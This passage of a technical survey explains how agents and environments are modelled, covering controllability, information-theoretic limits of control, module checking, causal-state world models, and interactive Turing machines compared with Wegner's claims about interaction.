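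Models built from measure-preserving or continuous maps are simple to open, but coupling one to an agent can produce a map that is no longer measure-preserving or continuous. Take the numbers from 0 up to 1, arranged in a circle, and two inputs. Input 0 leaves the number where it is, and input 1 moves it halfway round the circle. Both maps preserve length and are continuous. Suppose an agent selects input 0 when the number is below 1/2 and input 1 otherwise. The coupled map sends the whole circle, which has length 1, into the lower half, which has length 1/2, so it doesn't preserve length. It isn't continuous either, because a number just below 1/2 stays there while 1/2 moves to 0.

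*Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations* raises the worry that an agent can't steer a system whose dynamics necessarily mix everything up. Preserving measure under each input doesn't prevent steering, provided the agent can choose the input after observing the state. If someone fixed the whole sequence of inputs in advance, the combined map would preserve length and the numbers would stay as spread out as before.

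*Realizability for Finite State Reactive Agents* shows which transformations of symbol sequences a finite machine can carry out step by step. A finite machine can implement a deterministic rule if and only if the rule produces one output symbol for each input symbol, is causal, and has finite memory. A rule is causal if later inputs never change earlier outputs. It has finite memory if the possible pasts fall into finitely many classes and any two pasts in the same class lead to the same outputs for every future input. A rule whose first output depends on whether the complete input has even length isn't causal, because the machine would have to produce that output before the input's length was known. A rule that outputs 1 whenever the number of 1s so far is a perfect square is causal, but no finite machine can implement it, because the gaps between squares keep growing.

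### Closing the system again

Putting an automaton's unread word into the state closes the automaton, and the same device works for any open model, with an infinite sequence of future inputs in place of the word. Given an update map f(y, a), define a new map on pairs of a state and such a sequence:

F(y, (a₁, a₂, a₃, …)) = (f(y, a₁), (a₂, a₃, …)).

The map uses the first input to update y and then deletes that input, so its effect on the sequence is the shift map. In continuous time, Willems writes φ(t, x, u) for the state the system reaches from x after time t under the input function u. The closed version takes the pair (x, u) to φ(t, x, u) together with what remains of u after time t.

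The construction always works mathematically, but it turns every choice made during the run into part of the starting state. It also greatly increases the number of states. The room has 11 temperatures, but its closed version has infinitely many states because there are infinitely many sequences of heater settings.

The sequence also does not record how an agent would have responded to different observations. Replacing the sequence in the state with the agent's policy keeps this information. At each step, the system takes the action that the policy gives for an empty history and produces an observation. It then keeps only the part of the policy that covers histories beginning with that action and observation. This is again a closed system, and it differs from an environment coupled to a Moore or Mealy agent mainly in that the policy need not have finite memory.

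### What the choices assume

Anyone writing a coupled model has to decide who moves first. A Moore agent acts before it observes anything, while a Mealy agent observes first. This often makes little difference, since the sequences action, observation, action, … and observation, action, observation, … differ only at the beginning. Rosas and colleagues therefore treat whether an observation comes before or after the action with the same time index as a convention. The order matters more when both machines are Moore machines, because they move simultaneously and neither can respond to the other's current output. That suits rock-paper-scissors, where seeing the other player's hand first would ruin the game, but not chess, where each player sees the other's move before replying. In the room example, the simultaneous version overshot by a degree on each side.

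A map such as e: Y × A → Y × S also assumes that every action is available in every state. The model of the room therefore has to specify what happens if the heater is on at 25 degrees, which is that the temperature stays the same. In chess, most moves are illegal in most positions. The modeller can treat an illegal move as a pass or a loss, but either choice adds a rule to the game. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) calls an interface with a constant set of actions "simple", and also defines Moore machines whose available actions depend on their current output, so a model of chess could allow only legal moves.

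Both machines also share a clock, and each step contains one action and one observation. Only the order of the steps matters, so a chess program that computes for an hour still uses one step, and the board doesn't change in the meantime. Jaeger (2020), in *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, argues that this picture suits digital computers, which take an input, compute without accepting further input, and return an output. Brains, in contrast, interact with their surroundings continuously.

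A model with a shared clock can still represent an agent that takes time to think. The modeller makes the steps short, adds "wait" to the set of actions and puts the unfinished computation into the agent's state. If each step lasts a hundredth of a second, a goalkeeper who needs a fifth of a second to react waits for twenty steps while the ball keeps moving.

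## What changes when the inputs are left free

In a closed deterministic model, any state the system can reach from its starting state is one it will reach, because each state has only one trajectory. With free inputs, whether it reaches a state can depend on the inputs. Three steps after 19 degrees, the room with the heater can be at 16, 18, 20 or 22 degrees, but only one of the eight possible sequences of settings takes it to 16. Control theorists usually want to know whether some input brings about a result, while engineers who verify a machine want to know whether it behaves correctly for every input.

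### Reachable states

Consider a cart on a straight track, with state x = (p, v), where p is its position and v its velocity. If nothing pushes the cart, its velocity stays the same and its position increases by v at each step. This is a linear system, because the update map multiplies the state by a fixed matrix:

x′ = Ax, with A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

From (0, 1) the cart goes through (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on. This single sequence, the orbit of (0, 1), is all the closed model contains about that starting state.

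To open the model, add a number u that someone chooses at each step, and a vector B that specifies what u changes:

x′ = Ax + Bu.

A starting state now has a reachable set, which contains every state that some sequence of inputs leads to. If B = (0, 1), the input is a push that changes the velocity. If the cart starts at rest at position 0, two pushes u₁ and u₂ bring it to (u₁, u₁ + u₂). Two pushes can therefore bring it to any target (p, v), with u₁ = p and u₂ = v − p. For example, a push of 5 and then a push of −5 bring the cart to rest at position 5.

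After k steps from the zero state, the cart's state is B·u_k + AB·u_{k−1} + … + A^{k−1}B·u₁, so the inputs can reach exactly the linear combinations of the vectors B, AB, A²B and so on. If the state consists of n numbers (two for the cart), only the first n of these vectors matter, because every later one is a linear combination of them. This leads to Kalman's rank condition. A linear system is controllable, meaning that inputs can take it from any state to any other, if and only if the matrix with columns B, AB, …, A^{n−1}B has rank n, which means it has n linearly independent columns.

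| What the input changes | B | AB | Rank of [B, AB] | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | Yes |
| Position | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

In the second case, it is as if someone could lift the rolling cart and put it down elsewhere on the track without changing its speed. From (0, 1) they can move it to any position in one step, but they can never stop it, so the reachable set is the line of states with v = 1.

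The rank condition puts no limit on the size of the inputs. If no push can exceed 1 in either direction, stopping at position 5 takes five steps instead of two. The pushes 1, 1, −1, 0, −1 take the cart through (0, 1), (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 1) to (5, 0). Controllability also does not mean that the system can stay in a state it has reached. The cart can reach position 5 with velocity 3, but one step later it is at position 8 whatever the push.

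The definition also extends to systems that are neither linear nor deterministic. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd call a system controllable at x if, for every state x′, at least one input can take it from x to x′, and perfectly controllable if the input does so with probability 1. The cart is not controllable under this definition, because their model has a single step and a push does not affect the cart's position until the next step. It becomes controllable if two consecutive pushes count as one input.

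For noisy systems, Touchette and Lloyd use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, to measure what control cannot achieve. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the entropy is the sum of pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47. The control loss is the entropy that remains in the next state when the present state and the input are known. It is averaged over present states, with the inputs chosen to make it as small as possible. If the heater follows its setting nine times in ten and does the opposite otherwise, the control loss is 0.47 bits. The control loss cannot exceed the entropy of the noise. Here the two are equal, because the temperature change shows whether the heater followed its setting.

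### How far feedback can reduce entropy

The agent on the circle makes a half-turn only from the upper half, so every number ends up in the lower half. Entropy measures how much this rule achieves. A number spread evenly over an interval of length L has entropy log₂ L, so the rule removes 1 bit by lowering the entropy from 0 for the whole circle to −1 for the lower half. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and only the difference matters here.

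Control theorists call a controller open-loop if it selects inputs without information about the state, and closed-loop if it uses such information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, prove a limit on what the information is worth:

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The left-hand side is the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves, and ΔH_open is the greatest reduction any open-loop controller could achieve. The last term is the mutual information between the state X and the controller's input C, H(X) − H(X|C), which is how much learning the input would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the state.

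On the circle, ΔH_open is 0, because staying put and making a half-turn each leave the entropy unchanged, and choosing between them at random cannot reduce it. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the input reveals only which half the number was in. The bound is therefore 0 + 1 = 1 bit, and the rule attains it.

Touchette and Lloyd give a discrete version, in which the state is a bit and the controller can leave it alone or negate it. If the controller reads the bit and negates it only when it is 1, the result is always 0. This removes 1 bit of entropy if the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the bit had only a one-in-ten chance of being 1, the controller gathers 0.47 bits of information and removes 0.47 bits of entropy.

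The proof is short. Touchette and Lloyd observe that, once a closed-loop controller has selected an input c, it is in the same position as an open-loop controller. It applies one map to every state the system might be in. The difference is that these are now only the states that lead it to select c. Their entropy falls by at most ΔH_open, so

H(X|c) − H(X′|c) ≤ ΔH_open,

where X′ is the next state. The same holds on average over all inputs, with C in place of c. *Proof Explained*, a post about the theorem, completes the argument by adding H(X) to both sides and rearranging. Since knowing the input can't increase uncertainty about the next state, H(X′) is at least H(X′|C), and therefore

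H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + H(X) − H(X|C) = ΔH_open + I(X; C).

The states that lead to c can have almost any distribution, so ΔH_open has to be the maximum over all starting distributions, not just its value for the actual one. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a companion post, states this explicitly. Using only the actual distribution can make the bound too low. For example, a marble is equally likely to be in any of four cups. Lever L tips cups 1 and 2 into a bowl, and lever R does the same with cups 3 and 4. Pulling a lever blindly reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1.5. Someone who knows which pair of cups contains the marble has 1 bit of information and can always get it into the bowl, which removes all 2 bits. This exceeds the 1.5 bits obtained by adding that 1 bit to the 0.5 removed blindly. But if the marble had been equally likely to be in cup 1, cup 2 or the bowl,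 pulling L blindly would have removed log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The correct bound is therefore about 2.58 bits, which is more than the 2 bits removed.

Blind control can remove a lot of entropy when a map merges states. Leaving the heater off for ten steps brings the room to 15 degrees from any of its 11 temperatures, which removes all 3.46 bits without a thermometer. A fall in entropy alone is therefore no evidence that something has information about its surroundings. The companion post compares earplugs with noise-cancelling headphones. Both reduce the sound that reaches the ear, but only the headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse. If something reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, the mutual information between its actions and the state must be at least as large as the excess. The post treats this as a step towards showing that successful optimisers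 need a model of their environment, though having mutual information with the environment is much weaker than having a model of it.

Touchette and Lloyd summarise their result as a limit of one bit of entropy reduction per bit of information. The limit holds for the total, but successive bits can reduce the entropy by very different amounts. In a game from the companion post, a computer picks a random 5-bit string and a player enters another. The output is 00000 if the strings match, and the computer's string if they don't. The best blind player reduces the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing the first bit of the computer's string lets a player reduce it only to 4.85. A player who sees four bits can reduce it to 2.83, and one who sees all five can reduce it to 0. Entering the exact opposite of the computer's string also requires seeing all five bits, but it leaves the entropy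 at 5.

The theorem also bears on the worry about mixing in *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, because it implies that a controller needs more information to steer a system that mixes. Chaotic systems stretch small differences, so a narrow range of possible states grows wider at each step. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that holds such a system near a target by making small adjustments, each of which leaves the system chaotic. If the range doubles at each step under the least chaotic of these adjustments, the controller has to gather at least 1 bit per step just to stop the range from growing.

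The bound covers a single step. According to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), the version for several steps is very weak. It adds up the information that each input shares with the state at that moment, and guarantees only that some strategy stays within the total. Other strategies may exceed it, because the sum leaves out correlations between earlier measurements and the current input, which matter when the agent has a memory.

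Entropy also doesn't measure where the system ends up. A rule that gathered the whole circle into the upper half would remove the same 1 bit, even if the agent wanted the lower half.

### Checking a machine against every environment

A question can have different answers for an open model and a closed one, even when both have exactly the same possible runs. *Module Checking*, by Kupferman and Vardi, describes two machines that repeatedly boil water and serve tea or coffee. The first chooses the drink itself, while the second lets the customer choose. Kupferman and Vardi count the first machine as closed, although its model gives only a set of possible next states, without probabilities.

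In the logic CTL, engineers write the property "it is always possible for the machine to serve tea eventually" as AG EF tea. A and E mean "on every run from here" and "on some run from here", while G and F mean "at every moment" and "at some moment". The formula requires that, at every moment of every run, some continuation leads to tea. The first machine satisfies it because tea remains an option each time it chooses. The second does not, because its customers might all want coffee. Ordinary model checking, which tests a formula against the tree of all possible runs, still returns "yes" for both machines because their trees are the same.

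Kupferman and Vardi replace this test with module checking. They divide the states into system states, where the machine makes the next move, and environment states, where the customer does. An environment may remove any options at an environment state as long as it leaves at least one, and it may remove different options at different times. One customer might drink only coffee, while the next is happy with either. The machine passes if the formula holds in every tree that such removals can produce.

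A closed machine satisfies either a formula or its negation, but an open machine may satisfy neither. The second drink machine satisfies neither AG EF tea nor its negation, because the formula fails if everyone wants coffee and holds if everyone is happy with either drink.

For many properties, however, the distinction makes no difference. Removing branches cannot falsify a formula that only makes claims about all runs, such as "the machine never serves a drink before boiling the water". Ordinary model checking gives the right answer for these formulas, and for linear-time logics, which describe one run at a time. It can give the wrong answer for formulas that use E, because E requires that some option remain available.

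When formulas may use E, checking can take much longer. The journal version of *Module checking* (Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, 2001) also reports that CTL model checking takes linear time, whereas CTL module checking is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can therefore solve module checking in exponential time, but no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time.

The hardness proof starts from the satisfiability problem for CTL, which is to determine whether any tree of labelled states makes a given formula true. Researchers already knew that this problem was EXPTIME-complete. Kupferman and Vardi build a machine whose system states carry no labels, and give each of them a companion environment state, a "ghost", with one branch to a state labelled q and another to a state without the label. The original state counts as labelled q if the environment keeps the first branch, and as unlabelled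 if the environment removes it. The possible environments correspond to the possible labellings of the tree, so checking the machine against every environment is as hard as searching through every labelling.

The exponential growth is in the length of the formula. *Enriched MU-Calculi Module Checking* (2008) notes that the time remains linear in the size of the model, which helps when the machine is large and the specification is short. Some formulas with E are also easy. Kupferman and Vardi show that module checking takes linear time for formulas of the form AG EF, so the question about tea is no harder than it was before, though it needs a different algorithm.

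Another way to bring in the environment is to use a logic that refers to strategies, such as ATL, which can express that a group of agents can guarantee a result. Module checking is not a special case of model checking for these logics, although *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017) recalls that it was long believed to be one. The work that overturned this belief also showed that combining the two approaches can express properties that neither can express separately.

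### Predicting actions that never happen

A predictive model also depends on which inputs it leaves free. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things one could model when an agent interacts with an environment. Each is a channel, a rule that gives the probabilities of output sequences for every input sequence.

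The environment channel is an open model that takes actions as inputs and gives probabilities for observations. The agent channel is also open, but takes observations as inputs and gives probabilities for actions. Coupling the two produces the joint process, a closed model that has no inputs and gives the probabilities of the actions and observations that occur.

For each channel, Baltieri and colleagues define the smallest model that predicts as well as the complete history does. Its states, called causal states, are classes of histories that lead to the same predictions. Two histories belong to the same causal state of the environment if, for every possible future sequence of actions, future observations have the same probabilities after either history. For the agent, future actions must have the same probabilities for every possible future sequence of observations. For the joint process,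 future sequences of actions and observations together must have the same probabilities.

Their example is an environment with one hidden bit. Action 0 resets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and action 1 holds it as it is. After either action, the agent observes the bit through a noisy sensor. Suppose the sensor is wrong 10% of the time. If the agent resets the bit and observes a 1, the probability that the bit is 1 is 0.9. Each further hold followed by a 1 multiplies the odds by nine:

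- after one 1, the odds are 9 to 1 and the belief is 0.9
- after two, they are 81 to 1 and the belief is 0.988
- after three, they are 729 to 1 and the belief is 0.9986

and so on without end. No two of these beliefs make the same predictions. If the agent holds again, the probability of observing a 1 is 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the belief, which gives 0.82, 0.890 and 0.899 for the three beliefs above. The environment model therefore has infinitely many causal states.

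Now couple this environment to a controller with three memory states, α, β and γ. In α it resets the bit and moves to β. In β it holds the bit, then moves to γ if it observes a 1 and back to α if it observes a 0. In γ it holds once more and returns to α. It never holds more than twice in a row, so most of the infinitely many beliefs never occur. In α the belief doesn't matter, because the reset is about to make it irrelevant. That leaves five causal states for the joint process:

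| Controller | Belief that the bit is 1 | Next action | Probability of observing a 1 | State after a 1 | State after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Irrelevant | Reset | 0.5 | β, 0.9 | β, 0.1 |
| β | 0.9 | Hold | 0.82 | γ, 0.988 | α |
| β | 0.1 | Hold | 0.18 | γ, 0.5 | α |
| γ | 0.988 | Hold | 0.890 | α | α |
| γ | 0.5 | Hold | 0.5 | α | α |

The agent model has three causal states, one for each memory state. Baltieri and colleagues show that the joint model is no larger than the product of the sizes of the agent and environment models if the pair of environment state and agent state is sufficient to predict the joint future. This condition does not always hold. Here the bound would be infinite even if it did, because the environment model has infinitely many states.

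### The environment as one agent encounters it

Baltieri and colleagues get a finite environment model from the coupled system by keeping actions as inputs but accepting only those that have a positive probability given the history. After any other action, the model outputs a failure symbol forever. In the example, the model accepts only "reset" when the controller is in α and only "hold" in the other four cases. It has six causal states, the five in the table and a failure state.

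The main theorem is that the joint model always determines this restricted model. Each causal state of the joint process corresponds to exactly one state of the restricted model, and every restricted state except failure arises in this way, so the restricted model can have at most one state more than the joint model. This holds because two histories in the same joint causal state give the same probability P(a, o) to each pair of next action and observation, and hence the same total probability P(a) to each action. If P(a) is positive, the restricted model predicts observation o with probability P(a, o)/P(a), which is the same for both histories. If P(a) is 0, both lead to failure. After any pair that can occur, the two extended histories are again in the same joint causal state, so the argument repeats for every later step.

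The restricted model can also be smaller. Suppose two joint states differ only in how likely the agent is to choose each of its available actions. Dividing by P(a) removes that difference, and the two become one state. (The quotient is a conditional probability, which need not equal the effect of setting the action from outside, although it does in this example because the history determines the controller's action.)

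For an action with P(a) = 0, the quotient is 0/0, and the failure symbol marks it as undefined. No amount of data from the coupled system can supply the missing value. For example, a second environment could be identical to the first except that a third hold in a row destroys the sensor. The controller never holds three times in a row, so the joint process has the same five states with the same probabilities in both environments. Recording the controller would therefore never reveal which environment it was in, but someone who took over the controls could find out quickly by holding three times in a row.

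An agent that compares options before acting would need those missing answers. A deterministic policy, like this controller's, allows only one action after each history. In the restricted model, any other action leads to failure, so the model can't help the agent decide whether to depart from the policy.

If the controller sometimes chose an action at random, every sequence of actions would have a positive probability and the gap would close. But arbitrarily long runs of holds would then occur, so the restricted model would need infinitely many states, as would the joint model, by the theorem. The model is compact only because the agent leaves parts of the environment unexplored.

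The full environment is simpler than the contrast between six states and infinitely many makes it look. As a partially observed Markov decision process, it has only two states, the two values of the hidden bit. It has infinitely many when the states are classes of histories, one for each belief. A program can avoid listing these classes by storing the belief as a single number and updating it by Bayes' rule.

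Rounding the belief makes the list finite but can cause large errors later. A model that treated every belief above 0.9986 as 0.9986 would predict the next observation almost perfectly. But after ten 1s and then three 0s, all under "hold", its belief would fall to 0.5, while the correct belief would still be above 0.9999. Such sequences are rare because the sensor has to be wrong three times in a row.

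Baltieri and colleagues conclude that a compact representation inside a trained AI system, if learned from the agent's own behaviour, may be a model of the agent and environment together rather than of the environment under arbitrary actions. Researchers can't tell which it is by checking how accurately it predicts what happens next in normal operation, because both kinds of model make the same predictions there.

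## Turing machines that receive input while they run

Turing's choice machine is an open version of the Turing machine. It stops at certain points until an outside operator makes a choice. Turing mentions only one use for it, in working with axiomatic systems. The operator could decide which rule of inference to apply next, and the machine would write down the result.

An ordinary machine can replace this operator by trying every sequence of choices. If every choice is between 0 and 1, it can try 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, and it eventually writes down every proof that an operator could have found. A wrong choice only wastes time, because nobody outside the machine reacts to it. When a machine serves a customer, a wrong choice can also affect later requests, because the customer sees each reply before deciding what to ask for next.

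Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg (2013), in *Reactive Turing machines*, name three assumptions behind the standard Turing machine: all the input is on the tape at the start, the computation terminates, and the output is on the tape at the end. Two kinds of machine relax these assumptions. A persistent Turing machine receives a new input after each computation, and a reactive Turing machine can exchange a symbol with its surroundings at any step.

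### One computation per round

Goldin, Smolka and colleagues (2004), in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction*, leave the computation itself alone and change what happens between computations. Their persistent Turing machine has a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape and a work tape. One round, which they call a macrostep, goes as follows:

1. A word arrives on the input tape, and the output tape is blank.
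2. The machine starts in its initial control state and runs like any other Turing machine.
3. When it halts, the word on the output tape is its reply.
4. The input and output tapes become available for the next round, but the work tape keeps its contents.

A telephone answering machine fits this pattern. Suppose it accepts the commands "record", "play" and "erase", and stores its messages on the work tape.

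| Round | Input | Work tape before | Reply | Work tape after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | record A | blank | ok | A |
| 2 | play | A | A | A |
| 3 | record B | A | ok | AB |
| 4 | play | AB | AB | AB |
| 5 | erase | AB | ok | blank |
| 6 | play | blank | no messages | blank |

The command "play" gets three different replies, so the machine can be described by a function from input histories to replies, but not by one from input words to output words. The reply to "play" is always whatever the caller has recorded since the last "erase". Without the persistent work tape, the machine would have to answer "play" the same way every time. Goldin and colleagues call machines without this memory amnesic and prove that they are less expressive than machines with it.

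A deterministic persistent Turing machine is a Mealy machine whose state is the content of the work tape. Unlike a finite Mealy machine, it has infinitely many possible states, and a Turing machine computes the output and next state in each round. If that computation never halts, it produces neither. As Baeten and colleagues explain, the definition handles this case with a special state ∞ and a special output μ. Once the machine enters ∞, it stays there and outputs μ in every later round.

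Goldin and colleagues prove that their machines match a general class of transition systems, called interactive transition systems. A transition system is a set of states with labelled arrows between them. In an interactive one, each label pairs an input word with an output word, so round 4 above becomes an arrow from AB to itself labelled "play / AB". The match is one-to-one if machines with the same rounds count as one machine, and systems that differ only in the names of their states count as one system.

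An algorithm can list all the arrows that end in a reply by running the machine on every combination of work tape and input in parallel and recording each computation that halts. Conversely, a machine can keep the name of the current state on its work tape and search such a list for an arrow that fits the input. But no algorithm can tell in general whether a given input will ever get a reply, since that is the halting problem.

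Goldin and colleagues also hypothesise that persistent Turing machines capture the intuitive notion of sequential interactive computation. The idea, as *Topological Interpretation of Interactive Computation* (2019) explains it, is that each step from an input to an output is algorithmic and the machine keeps whatever information it needs between steps. Nobody can prove this hypothesis, because it equates a formal definition with an informal idea, as the Church–Turing thesis does for algorithms.

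Goldin (2000), in *Persistent Turing Machines as a Model of Interactive Computation*, suggests single-user databases and intelligent agents as applications. Serving one user at a time is a restriction, because the machine has a single stream of inputs and accepts each input only when it has finished with the last. For example, a caller who wants to interrupt a long message has to wait until it ends. The modeller can avoid this by having each round play one second of the message, the same remedy as for an agent that takes time to think.

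### Actions on single transitions

A reactive Turing machine can interact with its environment while it computes. An instruction of an ordinary Turing machine specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which control state to enter. Baeten and colleagues add a label to each instruction, which is either an action that others can observe or τ, which marks a silent internal step. Typical actions are c!d, which sends the symbol d along channel c, and c?d, which receives it. If every label is τ, the machine is an ordinary Turing machine.

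Two machines interact through a shared channel. One can send a symbol on it only when the other receives that symbol at the same moment. This joint step is silent, meaning that it cannot be observed from outside. In any other step, one machine acts and the other does not change. The machines therefore don't need a common clock, as coupled Moore or Mealy machines do.

*The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, a bachelor thesis by Erkens, gives a small example with two machines. One repeatedly sends the symbols a, a, a, #. The other copies each a to its tape and keeps track of whether the total number of a's received is odd or even. Whenever a # arrives, it sends 0 on a second channel if the total is odd and 1 if it is even. The totals are 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on, so the replies alternate between 0 and 1 although the message is always the same. An observer outside the pair sees only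 the replies.

Machines that interact can behave differently even if they allow the same sequences of symbols, so the usual test of equivalence in automata theory is too loose for them. Suppose one answering machine accepts either "record" or "play" after a caller connects. A second machine selects one of the two commands after the caller connects, without showing which, and accepts only that one. Both machines allow the sequences "connect, record" and "connect, play", but the second may not accept "play" when a caller wants to hear the messages.

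Baeten and colleagues use a stricter standard, branching bisimilarity. Roughly, two states are equivalent if each can match every action of the other and the resulting states are also equivalent. A state may take silent steps before matching an action, as long as those steps don't remove any options. The strictest version also preserves divergence, so a state from which silent steps can continue forever is not equivalent to one from which they must stop.

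The states of a reactive Turing machine's transition system are the machine's configurations. The system is computable because an algorithm can list every action available in any configuration. The length of that list has an upper bound because the machine has finitely many instructions. The central theorem is the converse, that for every computable transition system with such a bound, there is a reactive Turing machine that simulates it, even by the strictest standard of simulation.

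The simulating machine keeps a code for the current state on its tape. It silently computes the list of available actions, which Baeten and colleagues call the menu, and then enters a control state that offers the whole menu at once. When one of the actions occurs, the machine replaces the old code with the code of the new state and starts again. It can't offer the actions one after another, because moving on from an action would remove an option that the original system still allows. It therefore needs a separate control state for every possible menu, and the bound on the number of options keeps the number of menus finite. A menu also records whether the state is final, and τ can appear on it like any other action. With two visible actions and at most two options at a time, there are 2 × (1 + 3 + 9) = 26 possible menus.

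Some transition systems are not computable even though an algorithm can list all their transitions and final states. Reactive Turing machines can simulate these too, but only if the simulation may add endless silent computation. In an example from Baeten and colleagues, someone performs the action *a* any number of times, x, and then the action *b*. The resulting state is final exactly when program number x halts on input x. Suppose a machine could simulate this system with silent steps that always came to an end. To find out whether program 7 halts on input 7, one could perform *a* seven times and *b* once, wait for the silent steps to end, and check whether the machine was in a final state. The same method would work for every program number, which would solve the halting problem, so no such machine exists.

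The theorem implies that a single reactive Turing machine can simulate two running in parallel, because the pair forms a computable transition system with bounded branching. Goldin and colleagues had conjectured that parallel interaction is more expressive than sequential interaction. Baeten and colleagues disagree, at least for their own model. They say it's unclear how to define parallel composition for persistent machines, and they show that reactive machines can simulate every persistent machine. Erkens prefers reactive machines because their transition systems are always computable, whereas those of persistent machines may not be.

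### Is interaction more powerful than algorithms?

The computer scientist Peter Wegner claimed in 1997 that algorithms cannot express the behaviour of interactive machines. He concluded that the Church–Turing thesis fails once computation is taken to include interaction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes Turing's formulation of the thesis, which is that his machines can do anything that could be described as "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical".

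Wegner's formal argument is that a Turing machine starts with a finite input on its tape, but no finite tape can hold an interactive machine's input stream in advance, because an adversary can always add to it. Wegner is right that the full input isn't available at the start, since the caller in the example above could choose the seventh command after hearing the sixth reply. But this doesn't show that any reply is uncomputable, because each reply depends only on the finite part of the stream that has already arrived. The answering machine computes its thousandth reply from the first thousand commands, no matter who chose them or when.

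The University of Edinburgh course notes *Feedback on Wegner Paper* add that theorists had already modelled unending data. A lazy list, for example, ends in a function that generates further elements as a program needs them, and this function could take its values from the environment. The notes also object that Wegner neither formally defines an interactive system nor proves that such systems can do strictly more than algorithms.

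Wegner's other main evidence is a machine that repeats each input as its output. He argues that it is richer than any Turing machine because it can reproduce whatever the environment supplies, including the output of any Turing machine. He compares it to someone who knows nothing about chess but plays two masters at once, White against one and Black against the other, by copying each master's moves onto the other board. This person wins one game and loses the other, or draws both.

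The echo machine copies its input to its output, so its output is uncomputable only if its input is. A telephone line carrying the same input would produce the same output, so the result doesn't show that the machine has any special computing power.

Edinburgh's notes raise the more general objection that Wegner's distinction between interaction and concurrency depends on where the modeller draws the boundary. If two agents exchange messages and the model includes both, they form a concurrent system, for which Wegner accepts that an algorithm exists. If the model includes only one agent and treats the other as the environment, the included agent becomes an interaction machine. Baeten and colleagues' theorem about parallel machines makes this precise when both agents are reactive Turing machines.

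An unpredictable environment makes only a component's inputs unpredictable, but given those inputs, its replies are as computable as before. This holds even if, as Wegner could reply, drivers, customers and the weather are not Turing machines, or at least nobody has a program for them. *On the Executability of Interactive Computation* (2016) describes the usual setting in similar terms, as a component with a deterministic program in an unpredictable environment.

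### Where uncomputable behaviour can come from

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2001), in *Beyond the Turing Limit*, agree with Wegner that modern computing needs a new model, but not that interaction alone exceeds the power of Turing machines. At every step, their interactive Turing machine reads one symbol from an input port and writes one to an output port, with a special symbol meaning that there is no input or output at that step. It must respond to every real input symbol with a real output symbol after some finite delay. In their view, interaction makes the machine compute on infinite strings instead of finite ones, but does not let it solve uncomputable problems.

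They get beyond that limit by adding advice, a function f that gives the machine a string f(n) for each number n. The machine can obtain f(n) only after n steps. The string depends only on n, not on the input's content, and f need not be computable.

Their example shows how much advice can do. The input stream lists the descriptions of all Turing machines in order of length, and after each one the interactive machine must output 1 if the described machine accepts its own description and 0 if it doesn't. No interactive Turing machine can do this unaided. With advice, it can proceed as follows for a description of length n:

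1. It asks for f(n), which describes the "busy beaver" of length n. Of all the machines with descriptions of that length that halt on their own description, this one runs the longest.
2. It simulates the described machine and the busy beaver in alternation, one step at a time, each on its own description.
3. If the described machine halts first, the output is 1. If the busy beaver halts first, the described machine has outlasted every machine of its length that ever halts, so it will run for ever and the output is 0.

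In the proof, accepting means halting. Each piece of advice is a finite string that someone could build into an ordinary program, but no program can contain the whole infinite list.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen argue that the internet receives something like advice, because people keep changing its hardware and software in ways that no program set in advance. They model this as an infinite sequence of finite automata, each of which eventually passes control to the next. They note that only finitely many of the automata can have been active after any finite time. A single finite automaton could do everything those automata did, so nothing the internet has done so far could show that it can compute more than a Turing machine. The extra power requires an infinite future and upgrades that follow no computable pattern.

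Burgin (2007), in *Superrecursive Features of Interactive Computation*, lists five ways in which an interacting machine could compute something that no Turing machine can:

- The machine is itself more powerful than a Turing machine.
- It starts with uncomputable information.
- Its partner is more powerful than a Turing machine.
- The timing of their exchanges follows no computable rule.
- The places where they write on a shared tape follow no computable rule.

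Burgin calls the first three uninteresting because the power doesn't come from the interaction. To illustrate the fourth, he describes two machines that share a tape, one writing 0s and the other 1s. If they take turns, the tape reads 101010…, but if their relative speed keeps changing, the order of the symbols may be uncomputable. He claims that it can be uncomputable even at constant speeds, provided that their ratio is irrational. But if one machine runs √2 times as fast as the other and they start together, a program can calculate the order of the symbols, so the ratio has to be an uncomputable number.

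In all five cases, the system produces uncomputable output only after receiving something uncomputable. Burgin also proves that ordinary machines that interact according to a computable rule compute only what Turing machines can.

Wegner returned to the subject with Eberbach and Burgin in *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, where they prove that a chain of simple automata can accept any set of words. They build one automaton for each word in the set. Each automaton accepts its word and passes every other word to the next automaton. A word in the set eventually reaches the automaton that accepts it, while a word outside the set is passed along forever.

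The proof is correct, but the chain is an infinite lookup table. If no algorithm can list the words in the set, no algorithm can list the automata either, so whoever builds the chain has to know the set already. Wegner and colleagues say that their machine has no access to uncomputable information, but the choice of automata is itself uncomputable information. The chain also receives its only input at the beginning and passes messages in one direction, so it does not model a customer who reacts to replies.

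### Two claims about interaction

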